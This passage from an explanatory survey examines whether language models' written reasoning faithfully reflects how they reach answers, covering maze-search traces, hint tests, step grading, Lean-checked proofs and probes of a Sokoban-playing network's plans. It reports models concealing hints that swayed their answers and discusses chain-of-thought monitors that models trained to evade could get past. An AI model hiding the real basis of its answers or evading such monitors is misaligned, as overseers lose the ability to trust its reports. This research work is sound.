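The networks learned to write out the steps of a standard search algorithm, A*, before giving a route. A* gives each cell a score f = g + h, where g is the number of steps taken to reach it and h is its horizontal plus vertical distance from the goal. A cell 4 steps from the start, 3 columns and 2 rows from the goal, scores 4 + 5 = 9. The algorithm explores the lowest-scoring cell on its list, adds that cell's neighbours to the list, and repeats until it reaches the goal. Because every step follows a fixed rule, a program can check the written search as well as the route.

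Researchers trained a network on 500,000 mazes with narrow corridors and no loops. On new mazes of the same kind, it found a correct route 79.9 per cent of the time, and 97.7 per cent of those routes followed a valid written search, so a correct route was strong evidence of valid written reasoning. The evidence was weaker in a separate experiment, which used a smaller training set and tested a network on mazes that needed longer searches than any in that set. In the hardest group, the network solved 16.2 per cent of mazes, and only 51.8 per cent of its correct routes came with a valid search.

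The researchers also trained networks on swapped searches, pairing each maze and its correct route with a search from a different maze. If written searches help only because networks learn to carry them out, swapping them should remove the benefit. The table shows how often each network found a correct route. The "scattered-wall" mazes have walls at random positions, and the caves are open spaces carved by a random walk.

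| Training mazes | Test mazes | Trained on routes only | Trained on correct searches | Trained on swapped searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | Corridors | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Corridors | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Scattered walls | Scattered walls | not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Scattered walls | Caves | not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The networks trained on swapped searches never wrote a valid search. They generally described a search of a different maze, then gave a correct route through the maze they were given. Anyone who took the text as a record of their reasoning would be wrong about how they found the route.

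It isn't clear why irrelevant text helped so much. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than its meaning. When they swapped only some of the searches in a smaller training set, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share swapped approached 100 per cent. Writing more text also gives a network more passes to compute, whatever the words mean.

Even networks trained on correct searches sometimes gave a different route from the one their search had found. In about 7 to 8 per cent of responses, this mismatch was the first error the checker found, so the search itself had broken none of the rules of A*.

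Further training that rewarded correct answers could weaken the connection. On scattered-wall mazes, the scattered-wall network trained on correct searches increased its share of correct routes from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of those correct routes with a valid search fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. For the corridor network on corridor mazes, that share stayed at 97 to 98 per cent.

The length of the text was also a poor guide to how hard a network was working. The corridor network usually wrote more when A* needed a longer search on familiar corridor mazes (rank correlation 0.98), but the correlation was only 0.02 on scattered-wall mazes, which it hadn't trained on.

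These experiments show that a network can benefit from written reasoning that has nothing to do with the problem, but not that large language models usually work this way. The small networks had learned only about mazes, and some had trained on deliberately mismatched text. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a language model that had already trained on ordinary text, the results were different:

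| Test mazes | Routes only | Correct searches | Swapped searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors, same kind as in training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Long corridors with few branches | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with their earlier ones, because the model trained on swapped searches did far better than before any maze training. But training on routes alone did at least as well on all three kinds of maze, so there is little sign that the swapped searches helped. Correct searches gave a clear advantage on the long corridors, as one would expect if the model was using them.

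*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) describes a similar experiment with questions about short passages. The researchers trained small language models to name the type of question and quote the relevant fact before answering. Some models learned from correct steps and others from incorrect ones, but the final answers in the training examples were always right. Incorrect steps didn't consistently make the answers worse, and correct steps led to correct answers on only 28 per cent of test problems.

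### Hints that models don't mention

Researchers can't retrain every commercial model on text they control, but they can add a cue to a question and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they used cues such as a supposed expert's opinion to push models towards particular answers. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning didn't mention the cues.

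This design compares cases in which the written reasoning stays roughly the same but the answer changes. The post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that such cases show the text isn't the only thing determining the answer. The text may still contribute, as it did in four-in-a-row.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test newer models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

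Young applied the same approach to 12 models whose developers publish their parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. The faithfulness rate is then

number of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ number of influenced answers.

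The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the hint least often when they were told that they had given the same answer before (35.5 per cent), and much more often when they were told that the hint came from unauthorized access to the answer key (79.4 per cent).

The rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. For his main results, Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. His other method first searched for relevant words, such as "professor", and accepted any match. On hints that cited a professor's opinion, the faithfulness rate was 53.9 per cent with the judge and 97.3 per cent with the other method. If the reasoning mentions the professor but presents the professor's answer as the result of independent work,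 the word search would count it as faithful, but the judge might not.

The wording of the hints may also matter. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, almost double Anthropic's, and he thinks his more explicit hints are one likely reason. Some switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. If a model has no firm answer, a change to the prompt could change its answer, sometimes to the hinted option by chance. The model would then look unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that hadn't influenced it.

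In a rougher count based on keywords, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0 per cent of its reasoning texts and never in its answers. Young thinks the models suppress the information, but a short answer may omit it simply because it omits most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer would miss most of these cases.

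Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that written reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful. A network does many things at once, and a text that describes them one after another has to leave something out. They found that many of the texts that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. In some models, more than half did.

The objection is reasonable if the hint played a small part in the decision, but less convincing if the hint was the main reason for the answer, because an explanation that omits the main reason is misleading even if everything in it is true.

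### Hints that take work to use

The hints in these tests are also very easy to use. A model that reads "the expected answer is C" has nothing to work out, so it can follow the hint without writing about it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether models hide their reasoning when they do need to write it down.

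The researchers chose maths problems that each model had failed in all ten attempts, and required a number as the answer so that guessing wouldn't work. They then gave the model clues to the answer, some of which took several steps to decipher. If the model then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue. To find out which clues required written reasoning, they also tested whether the model could decipher each one without it.

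They used two standards of faithfulness. The strict one required the model to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed one also accepted reasoning that showed all the main steps from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. This reasoning fails the strict standard because it gives a false source for the calculation, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows the calculation itself.

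Models were unreliable by the strict standard, even with difficult clues. But METR found only three possible failures by the relaxed standard in 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning. The relaxed standard is often more useful for identifying a model's procedure because it tests whether the steps are visible.

Another language model could also usually detect from the text whether a model had used a clue. It was given the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that didn't. It did almost as well on easy clues, even though models often failed to acknowledge those.

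Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues more than 85 per cent of the time, so the researchers wrote an unusual prompt to make models use them. They acknowledge that the prompt may also have made models more likely to mention the clues.

More recent models show the same difference between simple and complex hints. Dhoot (2026) tested 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*. A simple hint stated a wrong answer directly. A complex one might number the answer letters from A = 0 and give the answer as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder after dividing X + D by 4. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, so the hint points to C.

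Models sometimes choose the wrong answer by chance even without a hint, so Dhoot measured how much more often they chose it when given a hint they didn't mention. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5 with simple hints, and was at most 5 points with complex hints. The main experiment used only 60 questions per model, and a language model judged whether the reasoning mentioned the hint.

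This doesn't show that the models would disclose every complex hint they used. They may have ignored complex hints because they couldn't decipher them or didn't try. When models did follow a complex hint, though, they generally wrote out the calculation.

Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning also depends on the model. Most of the models Dhoot tested had to write out their working to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could do it without writing anything. In another experiment, models usually wrote out their working even when they could have deciphered the hint silently, and the rate of concealment never exceeded 30 per cent for any combination of model and task. Dhoot suspects that training encourages this openness and warns that it could disappear if developers trained models to get past a monitor.

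A model may write out a difficult calculation because it needs to, but it doesn't necessarily use everything it writes. In four-in-a-row, models wrote out replies and counter-replies that they hardly needed for their final choice. A hint test wouldn't detect this, because it checks for influences missing from the text. Deleting the text can reveal written steps that make no difference.

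## Checking each step instead of the final answer

A reader can also check each line of a model's written reasoning for errors. This doesn't require knowing whether the model used the text to reach its answer, which the deletion and hint experiments were meant to test.

We can ask separately whether a worked answer is right, whether its written steps are valid, and whether those steps produced it. Valid steps guarantee a right answer, but a right answer can also follow invalid steps. Neither a right answer nor valid steps show that the model used those steps to produce the answer.

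Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, gives the example of a model asked to find 15 per cent of 80. It writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, then writes 80 × 0.2 = 12. The answer is right, but the model should have multiplied by 0.15. Advani mentions only this error, but the model also got the multiplication wrong, since 80 × 0.2 is 16, and the two errors cancel out.

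| Written steps | How the model got 12 | Right answer? | Valid steps? | Faithful steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 × 0.15 = 12 | by this calculation | yes | yes | yes |
| 80 × 0.15 = 12 | from memory | yes | yes | no |
| 80 × 0.2 = 12 | by making both errors | yes | no | yes |
| 80 × 0.2 = 12 | from memory | yes | no | no |

Checking the steps can tell the top two rows from the bottom two, but it can't settle whether the steps are faithful. It does offer a hint here. A model that really multiplied by 0.2 would probably have got 16, and a second slip is unlikely to have taken it to exactly 12, so the answer more likely came from somewhere other than the written steps. The hint is weaker in a multiple-choice test, where a bad argument can easily reach the right option by luck.

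*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) argues that evaluators should assess both the validity and the faithfulness of a model's reasoning, since accuracy alone is weak evidence of how the model reasons. One of its examples is a test question where a model must name the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The model can recall the phrase "appeal to ignorance" without working anything out. If it then added a perfect explanation, a marker would find nothing wrong, even though the explanation had played no part in producing the answer.

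### How often correct answers come with flawed steps

Advani collected 10,734 pieces of written reasoning from three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered science questions (ARC), school maths problems (GSM8K) and questions that require facts from more than one article (HotpotQA). Larger language models scored each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. Advani averaged the step scores for each piece of reasoning and counted it as flawed if the average was below 0.8. The table shows how often correct answers came with flawed reasoning.

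| Questions | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| Maths | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| Facts from several articles | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

A solution can score below 0.8 because of flaws much smaller than the "fundamentally flawed reasoning" that Advani says produced these answers. A two-step solution with one partly flawed step averages 0.75 and counts as flawed. A five-step solution with one completely wrong step averages exactly 0.8 and passes, although one wrong step can ruin a calculation.

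The rate also depends on how often the judges make mistakes. Suppose every step in a four-step solution is correct, but the judges wrongly give 0 to one correct step in ten. A single rejection lowers the average to 0.75 and fails the solution, so the probability of failure is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. A correct five-step solution fails only if the judges reject at least two steps, which happens about 8 per cent of the time.

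On a sample of 500 steps, the judges' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.657, or about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Nobody knows their real error rate, because judges who agree could all be wrong about the same step.

It isn't clear which judges produced the figures. The main text lists GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, using the three-point scale. The appendix lists DeepSeek and newer Gemini models, and has a yes-or-no question about whether the supplied context fully supports the step. With that question, a four-step solution with one partly flawed step would score 0.75 instead of 0.875 and count as "flawed". A strict judge might also reject a true statement because the context didn't contain it, which could raise the rate on factual questions. Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 but reports these rates only for 0.8.

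The study is therefore reasonable evidence that small models often write flawed steps before correct answers, but a different scorer could change the 50 to 69 per cent figure a lot.

Human markers found far fewer faulty explanations from some stronger models. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) tested models on 4,618 genuine definitions from an international standard and a falsified version of each. For example, the researchers removed "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter, leaving "variable used to define the structure and how it is trained". The models had to say whether each definition was true or false and explain why. The researchers then read 100 explanations of correct verdicts from each model, half about genuine definitions and half about falsified ones.

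| Model | Faulty explanations, genuine definitions | Faulty explanations, falsified definitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 16% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano without reasoning | 16% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning | 20% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning | 20% | 12% |

The fairest comparison is between the two GPT-5.2 rows. The model gave 14 faulty explanations in 100 without reasoning and none with it. But Claude Opus 4.6 gave 16 even with reasoning, so letting a model reason first doesn't guarantee a sound explanation.

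A true-or-false question also makes it easy to be right for a bad reason. Most of the models tended to reject definitions, often for faults they had made up. GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected 96 per cent of the falsified definitions and 84 per cent of the genuine ones. A model that rejects most definitions can be right about a falsified one without identifying what is missing from it.

GPT-5.2 explained its correct verdicts well, but it was not a good judge overall. With reasoning, it accepted only 33 per cent of the genuine definitions. Ejaz and colleagues also marked the explanation in the final answer, because the companies hide or summarize the reasoning that comes before it. And judging a definition doesn't involve a series of dependent decisions. Advani's study used different tasks and markers, so we can't tell from the gap between the two studies how much using a stronger model helps.

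### Rewarding answers or steps

Checking steps also matters in training. Outcome supervision rewards a model for a right final answer, while process supervision rewards it for each valid step. Outcome supervision would fully reward the model that wrote 80 × 0.2 = 12, reinforcing both errors, whereas process supervision would reward neither step.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made an early comparison of the two methods in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Both methods produced similar rates of right answers, but getting correct reasoning as well required feedback on the steps, or a grading model that imitated it. Their best system gave faulty reasoning in 3.4 per cent of its right answers, compared with 14.0 per cent for the previous best. The problems came from GSM8K, where Advani found rates of 44 to 63 per cent, but Uesato and colleagues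 used a much larger model and human markers.

A year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained one grader on final answers and another on human marks for individual steps, and had each pick the best of many solutions to every problem. The grader trained on steps picked a solution with the right answer 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the other. The step-trained grader scored a solution by multiplying its estimates of the probability that each step was correct, so a single doubtful step could sharply lower the score. If nine steps are certain and a tenth has a probability of 0.1, the product is 0.1, whereas an average like Advani's would be 0.91.

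Human marking is expensive, and few people can mark advanced mathematics. When OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems in early 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. One response is to train models to check proofs themselves. For DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and score it. A verifier can give the right score while listing faults that don't exist, so DeepSeek added another check on whether the faults were real. It then rewarded the proof-writing model for good proofs and for accurate assessments of its own work.

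Even perfect process supervision would reward a model only for writing valid steps. The model could find its answer in some other way and then write steps that satisfy the grader, so good marks for every step would not show that those steps produced the answer.

### How well automated graders spot a lucky answer

A grader that recognizes the right answer may be too generous to the reasoning that leads up to it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) include a test of this situation. A model writes a correct answer with a deliberately flawed justification, and the same model then judges what it wrote. If C is the share of cases in which the judgement matches the instruction and p is the share expected by chance, the score is

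(C − p) / (1 − p).

Across ten models, the average score was 0.58, compared with 0.79 when both the answer and the justification were supposed to be wrong. If chance is one half, as in a yes-or-no judgement, a score of 0.58 means the two matched 79 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored a perfect 1.00, and GPT-5 scored −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

These scores aren't detection rates, because GPT-5 may have written a sound justification when it was supposed to write a flawed one, then correctly judged it sound. GPT-4o's perfect score shows only that it agreed with itself. In a separate medical test, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more self-consistent models were more likely to repeat mistakes that doctors had confirmed. A model's approval of its own reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is valid. To measure detection, researchers would need correct answers with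 justifications that people had already found to be flawed.

Advani trained a much faster grader on labels from the original language-model judges. It caught 87 per cent of the texts those judges had labelled flawed, and 88 per cent of the texts it flagged had that label. The grader uses a numerical summary of the text's meaning and features such as its length and number of steps, and it doesn't redo any calculations. Asking the small models to criticize or verify their own steps slightly lowered their scores on average.

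### When the output is enough

Sometimes an output can be verified without grading the reasoning that produced it. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one is on a marked square. Anyone can test a plan by running its moves in a simulation that follows the game's rules. If every box ends on a marked square, the plan works, whether it came from careful reasoning or random guesses.

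To show that the plan is the shortest, the checker needs a reason why no shorter plan exists, and carrying out the plan doesn't provide one. Suppose a single box is three squares from its target in a straight line, with the player right behind it. Each push moves the box one square, so every solution needs at least three moves, and a three-move plan must be the shortest. A larger puzzle may have no such simple argument, and the checker may have to rule out a huge number of shorter plans.

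A good result is less informative when another player is involved. In game 2 of the stopping game, Player 1 should stop. If he continues and Player 2 carelessly stops at B, Player 1 gets 4 instead of 3, but continuing was still a mistake. An observer needs the three comparisons of backward induction to check the move itself. They prove that stopping is right even if Player 1 never made them, so an observer who only wants to know whether the move is right needs the steps to be valid but not faithful.

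Formal proof checkers apply the same principle to mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof so that a computer can check every step. A proof can leave a gap with the keyword "sorry", so readers have to check for remaining gaps and added assumptions. When OpenAI released proofs for ten long-open problems in August 2026, the code contained no "sorry", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

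OpenAI followed this with a much larger release on 6 October, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It consisted of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. By the project's own count, the Lean versions cover about 42 per cent of the main results, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For those results, mathematicians don't have to trust OpenAI or the model, but they still have to read the formal statement and its definitions, because Lean can't check whether these express the intended theorem.

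The other results have no such guarantee. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, Infobae reports, but he worries about serious errors among those without Lean proofs.

### A certified theorem with an uncertified proof

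Even when Lean accepts a proof, the argument in the accompanying paper may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a small example. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately bad proof factorizes the expression as

(x − 1)(x + 1)²

and claims that neither factor is negative. Both claims are false. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. As with 15 per cent of 80, two errors lead to a true conclusion.

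The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate this proof into Lean. The model replaced the incorrect factorization with the correct one, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong. Anyone who took the Lean result as evidence that the original argument was correct would have been misled.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One lemma in the paper gives a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different calculation. They claim only that the Lean code can't show that the paper is right, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according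 to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

Mathematicians care about the difference because they want to learn from a proof as well as know that the theorem is true. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), several of them told NPR that they believed the 166-page paper was technically correct but had so far learned very little from it.

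### What a certificate says about the next task

A proof checker such as Lean can make an unreliable system look perfect. Suppose a system's proofs are right only 5 per cent of the time, and its developer publishes only those that Lean accepts. Every published theorem will be true. If the developer then gives the system equally hard problems and can't check the proofs, about 19 out of 20 will be wrong.

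To estimate reliability, an observer has to know about the failures too. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. If each group corresponds to one problem, about 9 per cent of the problems led to a published result. That may be an impressive rate for open problems, but it doesn't show what the model did with the rest. It might have reported that it was stuck, or it might have produced thousands of confident but false proofs. Someone deciding whether to trust the model with a question that nobody can check would most want to know which it did, and the successful proofs don't show this. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

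Checking the proofs can't confirm how the model found them either. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but Lean would accept the same proofs if a hundred agents had worked on them for a month. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating claims like OpenAI's as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results.

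Some procedures also work only because a checker is available. A program could solve Sokoban puzzles by trying random plans in a simulation until one succeeded. Given enough time, it would output a working plan for every solvable puzzle, and an observer who saw only those plans might think it was good at planning. In a real warehouse with no simulation, its first random plan might get a box stuck in a corner.

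## Finding and changing plans inside a neural network

When a neural network solves a Sokoban puzzle, researchers can check its solution and also look for a plan inside the network. The network turns its input into a large set of numbers, called activations. Researchers can read and change any of these numbers, but working out what they mean is hard.

The simplest tool is a probe. It multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds up the results to get a score for each possible label, and picks the label with the highest score. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it and may not have planned anything. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but the model doesn't have to plan to produce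 them.

A causal intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello without being told the rules or shown a board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that probes could recover the whole board from the network's activations. When researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one.

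Even a successful intervention doesn't explain how the network computed the information. To learn that, researchers have to reverse-engineer the network, tracing which components produce the activations and which respond to them. Researchers have used all three methods on one design of Sokoban network, so it is a good case for comparing the methods.

### A network that plays better after a pause

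Guez and colleagues introduced the design, called DRC, in 2019. They trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, which rewards good play but supplies no planning algorithm or explicit model of the game. Its Sokoban levels have four boxes and four target squares on an 8-by-8 board. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible. The main version of DRC has three layers and runs through them three times, called ticks, before each move.

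The first hint of planning was in the network's behaviour. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that making the network wait six steps before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. (A later paper from the same group reports the same increase from showing the network the opening position ten times.) Waiting helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels the network could solve only after waiting, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without the wait.

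This suggests the extra ticks let the network take later consequences into account. But a network with no plan could also benefit from waiting if its rules of thumb needed several ticks to combine information from different parts of the board.

### Reading the plan square by square

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe's possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never, and its only input was one layer's 32 activations for that square.

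Ordinary accuracy is misleading here because the right answer for most squares is "never". If 90 per cent of squares are "never", a probe that always gives this answer is right 90 per cent of the time. Bush and colleagues instead calculated an F1 score for each of the five answers and averaged them. The F1 score combines how often the probe is right when it gives an answer with the share of true cases it finds. The probe that always answers "never" would score 0.95 for "never" and 0 for each direction, averaging 0.19.

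The probes did far better than similar ones given the board itself instead of the network's activations. Adding the neighbouring squares' activations made little difference, so the network seems to store its predictions square by square. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap.

The routes also changed as the network computed. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several often grew at once. In some levels a short route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the short one turned out to be blocked. The researchers made the network wait for five steps in 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation, and the probes' predictions of its later moves improved over those ticks.

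Probes can also help explain odd behaviour. The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plans were worse than usual when it began a circle, with an F1 score of 51 per cent compared with 68 per cent at matched moments in other games. The plans then improved faster, by 0.96 points per step instead of 0.60. Making the network wait six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. The circles mostly seem to give the network time to plan, though an observer who saw only the moves might count them as mistakes.

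### Forcing the network to take a worse route

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the network acts on these plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's activations to make it take the long one. In 200 levels the routes were for the player to walk, and in another 200 they were for pushing a box. They made each set by rotating and reflecting 25 original levels.

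A probe has a list of weights for each answer, and adding those weights to a square's activations pushes them towards that answer. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with untrained, random probes.

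| Edited layer | Long walk, trained probe | Long walk, random probe | Long push, trained probe | Long push, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Edits made with random probes worked surprisingly often, and their success rate varied widely from probe to probe. For walks in layer 3, the spread is so large that at least one of the five random probes must have succeeded in well over half the levels. The evidence is therefore clearest for pushes in layer 3, where the trained probes succeeded about twenty times as often as the random ones.

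One objection is that the edits only blocked the short route. The researchers repeated the "never" edit at every step, so a network that simply avoided squares marked "never" would have had to take the long route even without a plan. Bush and colleagues partly answer this with examples in which the arrows traced the long route within four steps of the start, so the edits changed the plan as well as the next move.

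### A harder test on standard levels

Hand-built levels with two clear routes may also make a network unusually easy to steer. Taufeeque and colleagues ran about 24,000 tests on a separately trained network of the same design, using difficult levels from a standard collection. They edited one square at a time and checked whether the box or player moved in the chosen direction.

They also controlled the size of each edit. If h is the list of activations and p is the probe's weights for "up", the probe's score for "up" is h · p. The smallest edit that raises this score to a chosen level α is

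h′ = h + max(0, α − h · p) × p / ‖p‖².

Suppose h = (2, 1) and p = (3, 4), so the score is 10. To reach 30, Taufeeque and colleagues would add 0.8 times p, which gives h′ = (4.4, 4.2). Bush and colleagues' method would add the whole of p whatever the starting score, which here would overshoot to 35. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores for the other directions to zero, and found they needed this more precise method to see an effect on the difficult levels.

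| Probe | F1 score for predictions | Edits that worked | At least one of three directions worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Player direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The researchers prefer the last column because the network often would not push a box where it would get stuck. But three attempts are more likely than one to produce a success, whatever caused the failures. If each attempt had an independent 49.3 per cent chance, at least one of the three would work 87 per cent of the time, so the 82.5 per cent figure alone doesn't show that the network was avoiding bad pushes.

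The player probe predicted future moves fairly well, but editing the network with it rarely changed them. Bush and colleagues had success rates of over 90 per cent when they edited the player's walk to the boxes. One likely reason for the difference is that the plan for the player matters only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the larger test included moves that the box plan probably determined. Bush and colleagues also edited many squares at once.

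### How the network builds its routes

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, from the same group, found that they could read the plan without probes. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. In 59 of the 96 channels, a high number on a square meant that the player or a box would later move from that square in a particular direction, or in one of several. The researchers called these path channels.

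The researchers then examined the kernels, which are small grids of weights that the network applies at every square. Suppose a box is on the first square of a row and its target is on the fourth, so the player has to push it right from squares 1, 2 and 3. In simplified form, the network does the following:

1. Kernels that respond to the picture of the board activate the "push right" channel at square 1, next to the box, and square 3, next to the target.
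2. Other kernels extend this activity by one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two parts meet at square 2.
3. Negative signals at the target stop the route from continuing past it.

If the route has to turn, weaker kernels pass the activity to a channel for another direction. When a route runs into a wall, the wall produces a negative signal, and the same kernels carry that signal back along the route, erasing the last few steps. If two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. The researchers tested this competition on a level with two equally good routes. When they removed the connections through which the routes suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

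They also cleared the path channels' memory of earlier steps, which lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Clearing the memory of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Part of this gap could be because there are more path channels, but clearing a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3 per cent.

Direct edits to the box channels changed the network's move in 86.3 per cent of cases, and direct edits to the player channels changed it in 53.2 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes found a representation that was predictive rather than causal, because the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. This criticism is reasonable for the player probe, since edits based on it changed the move in 20.7 per cent of cases, but it is too strong for the box probe, for which the figure was 82.5 per cent.

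The evidence for planning comes from channels that hold moves many steps ahead and from the kernels that connect them. Edits worked most often, 99.7 per cent of the time, on a group of channels that pass on the next move. That result doesn't show that the network plans, because a network with no plan would also need some signal for its next move.

### Is it search?

The researchers disagreed about what to call this algorithm. Bush and colleagues thought it resembled a search from both ends at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They had found no sign that it stored a value for each plan, and the benefit of waiting didn't depend on how many positions the A* algorithm had to examine.

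The 2025 account narrows the disagreement. The network builds competing pieces of routes, drops blocked ones and chooses between the rest, and Taufeeque and colleagues now describe the strength of a route as similar to a value. But a longer route doesn't get a lower value, even though the network loses reward with every step. The network usually takes the shorter route because it connects first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Whether this way of choosing counts as search depends on whether being first to connect counts as an evaluation. An ordinary search program might choose the same short route by comparing lengths, so the moves alone couldn't have shown which method the network used.

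### Planning a word ahead

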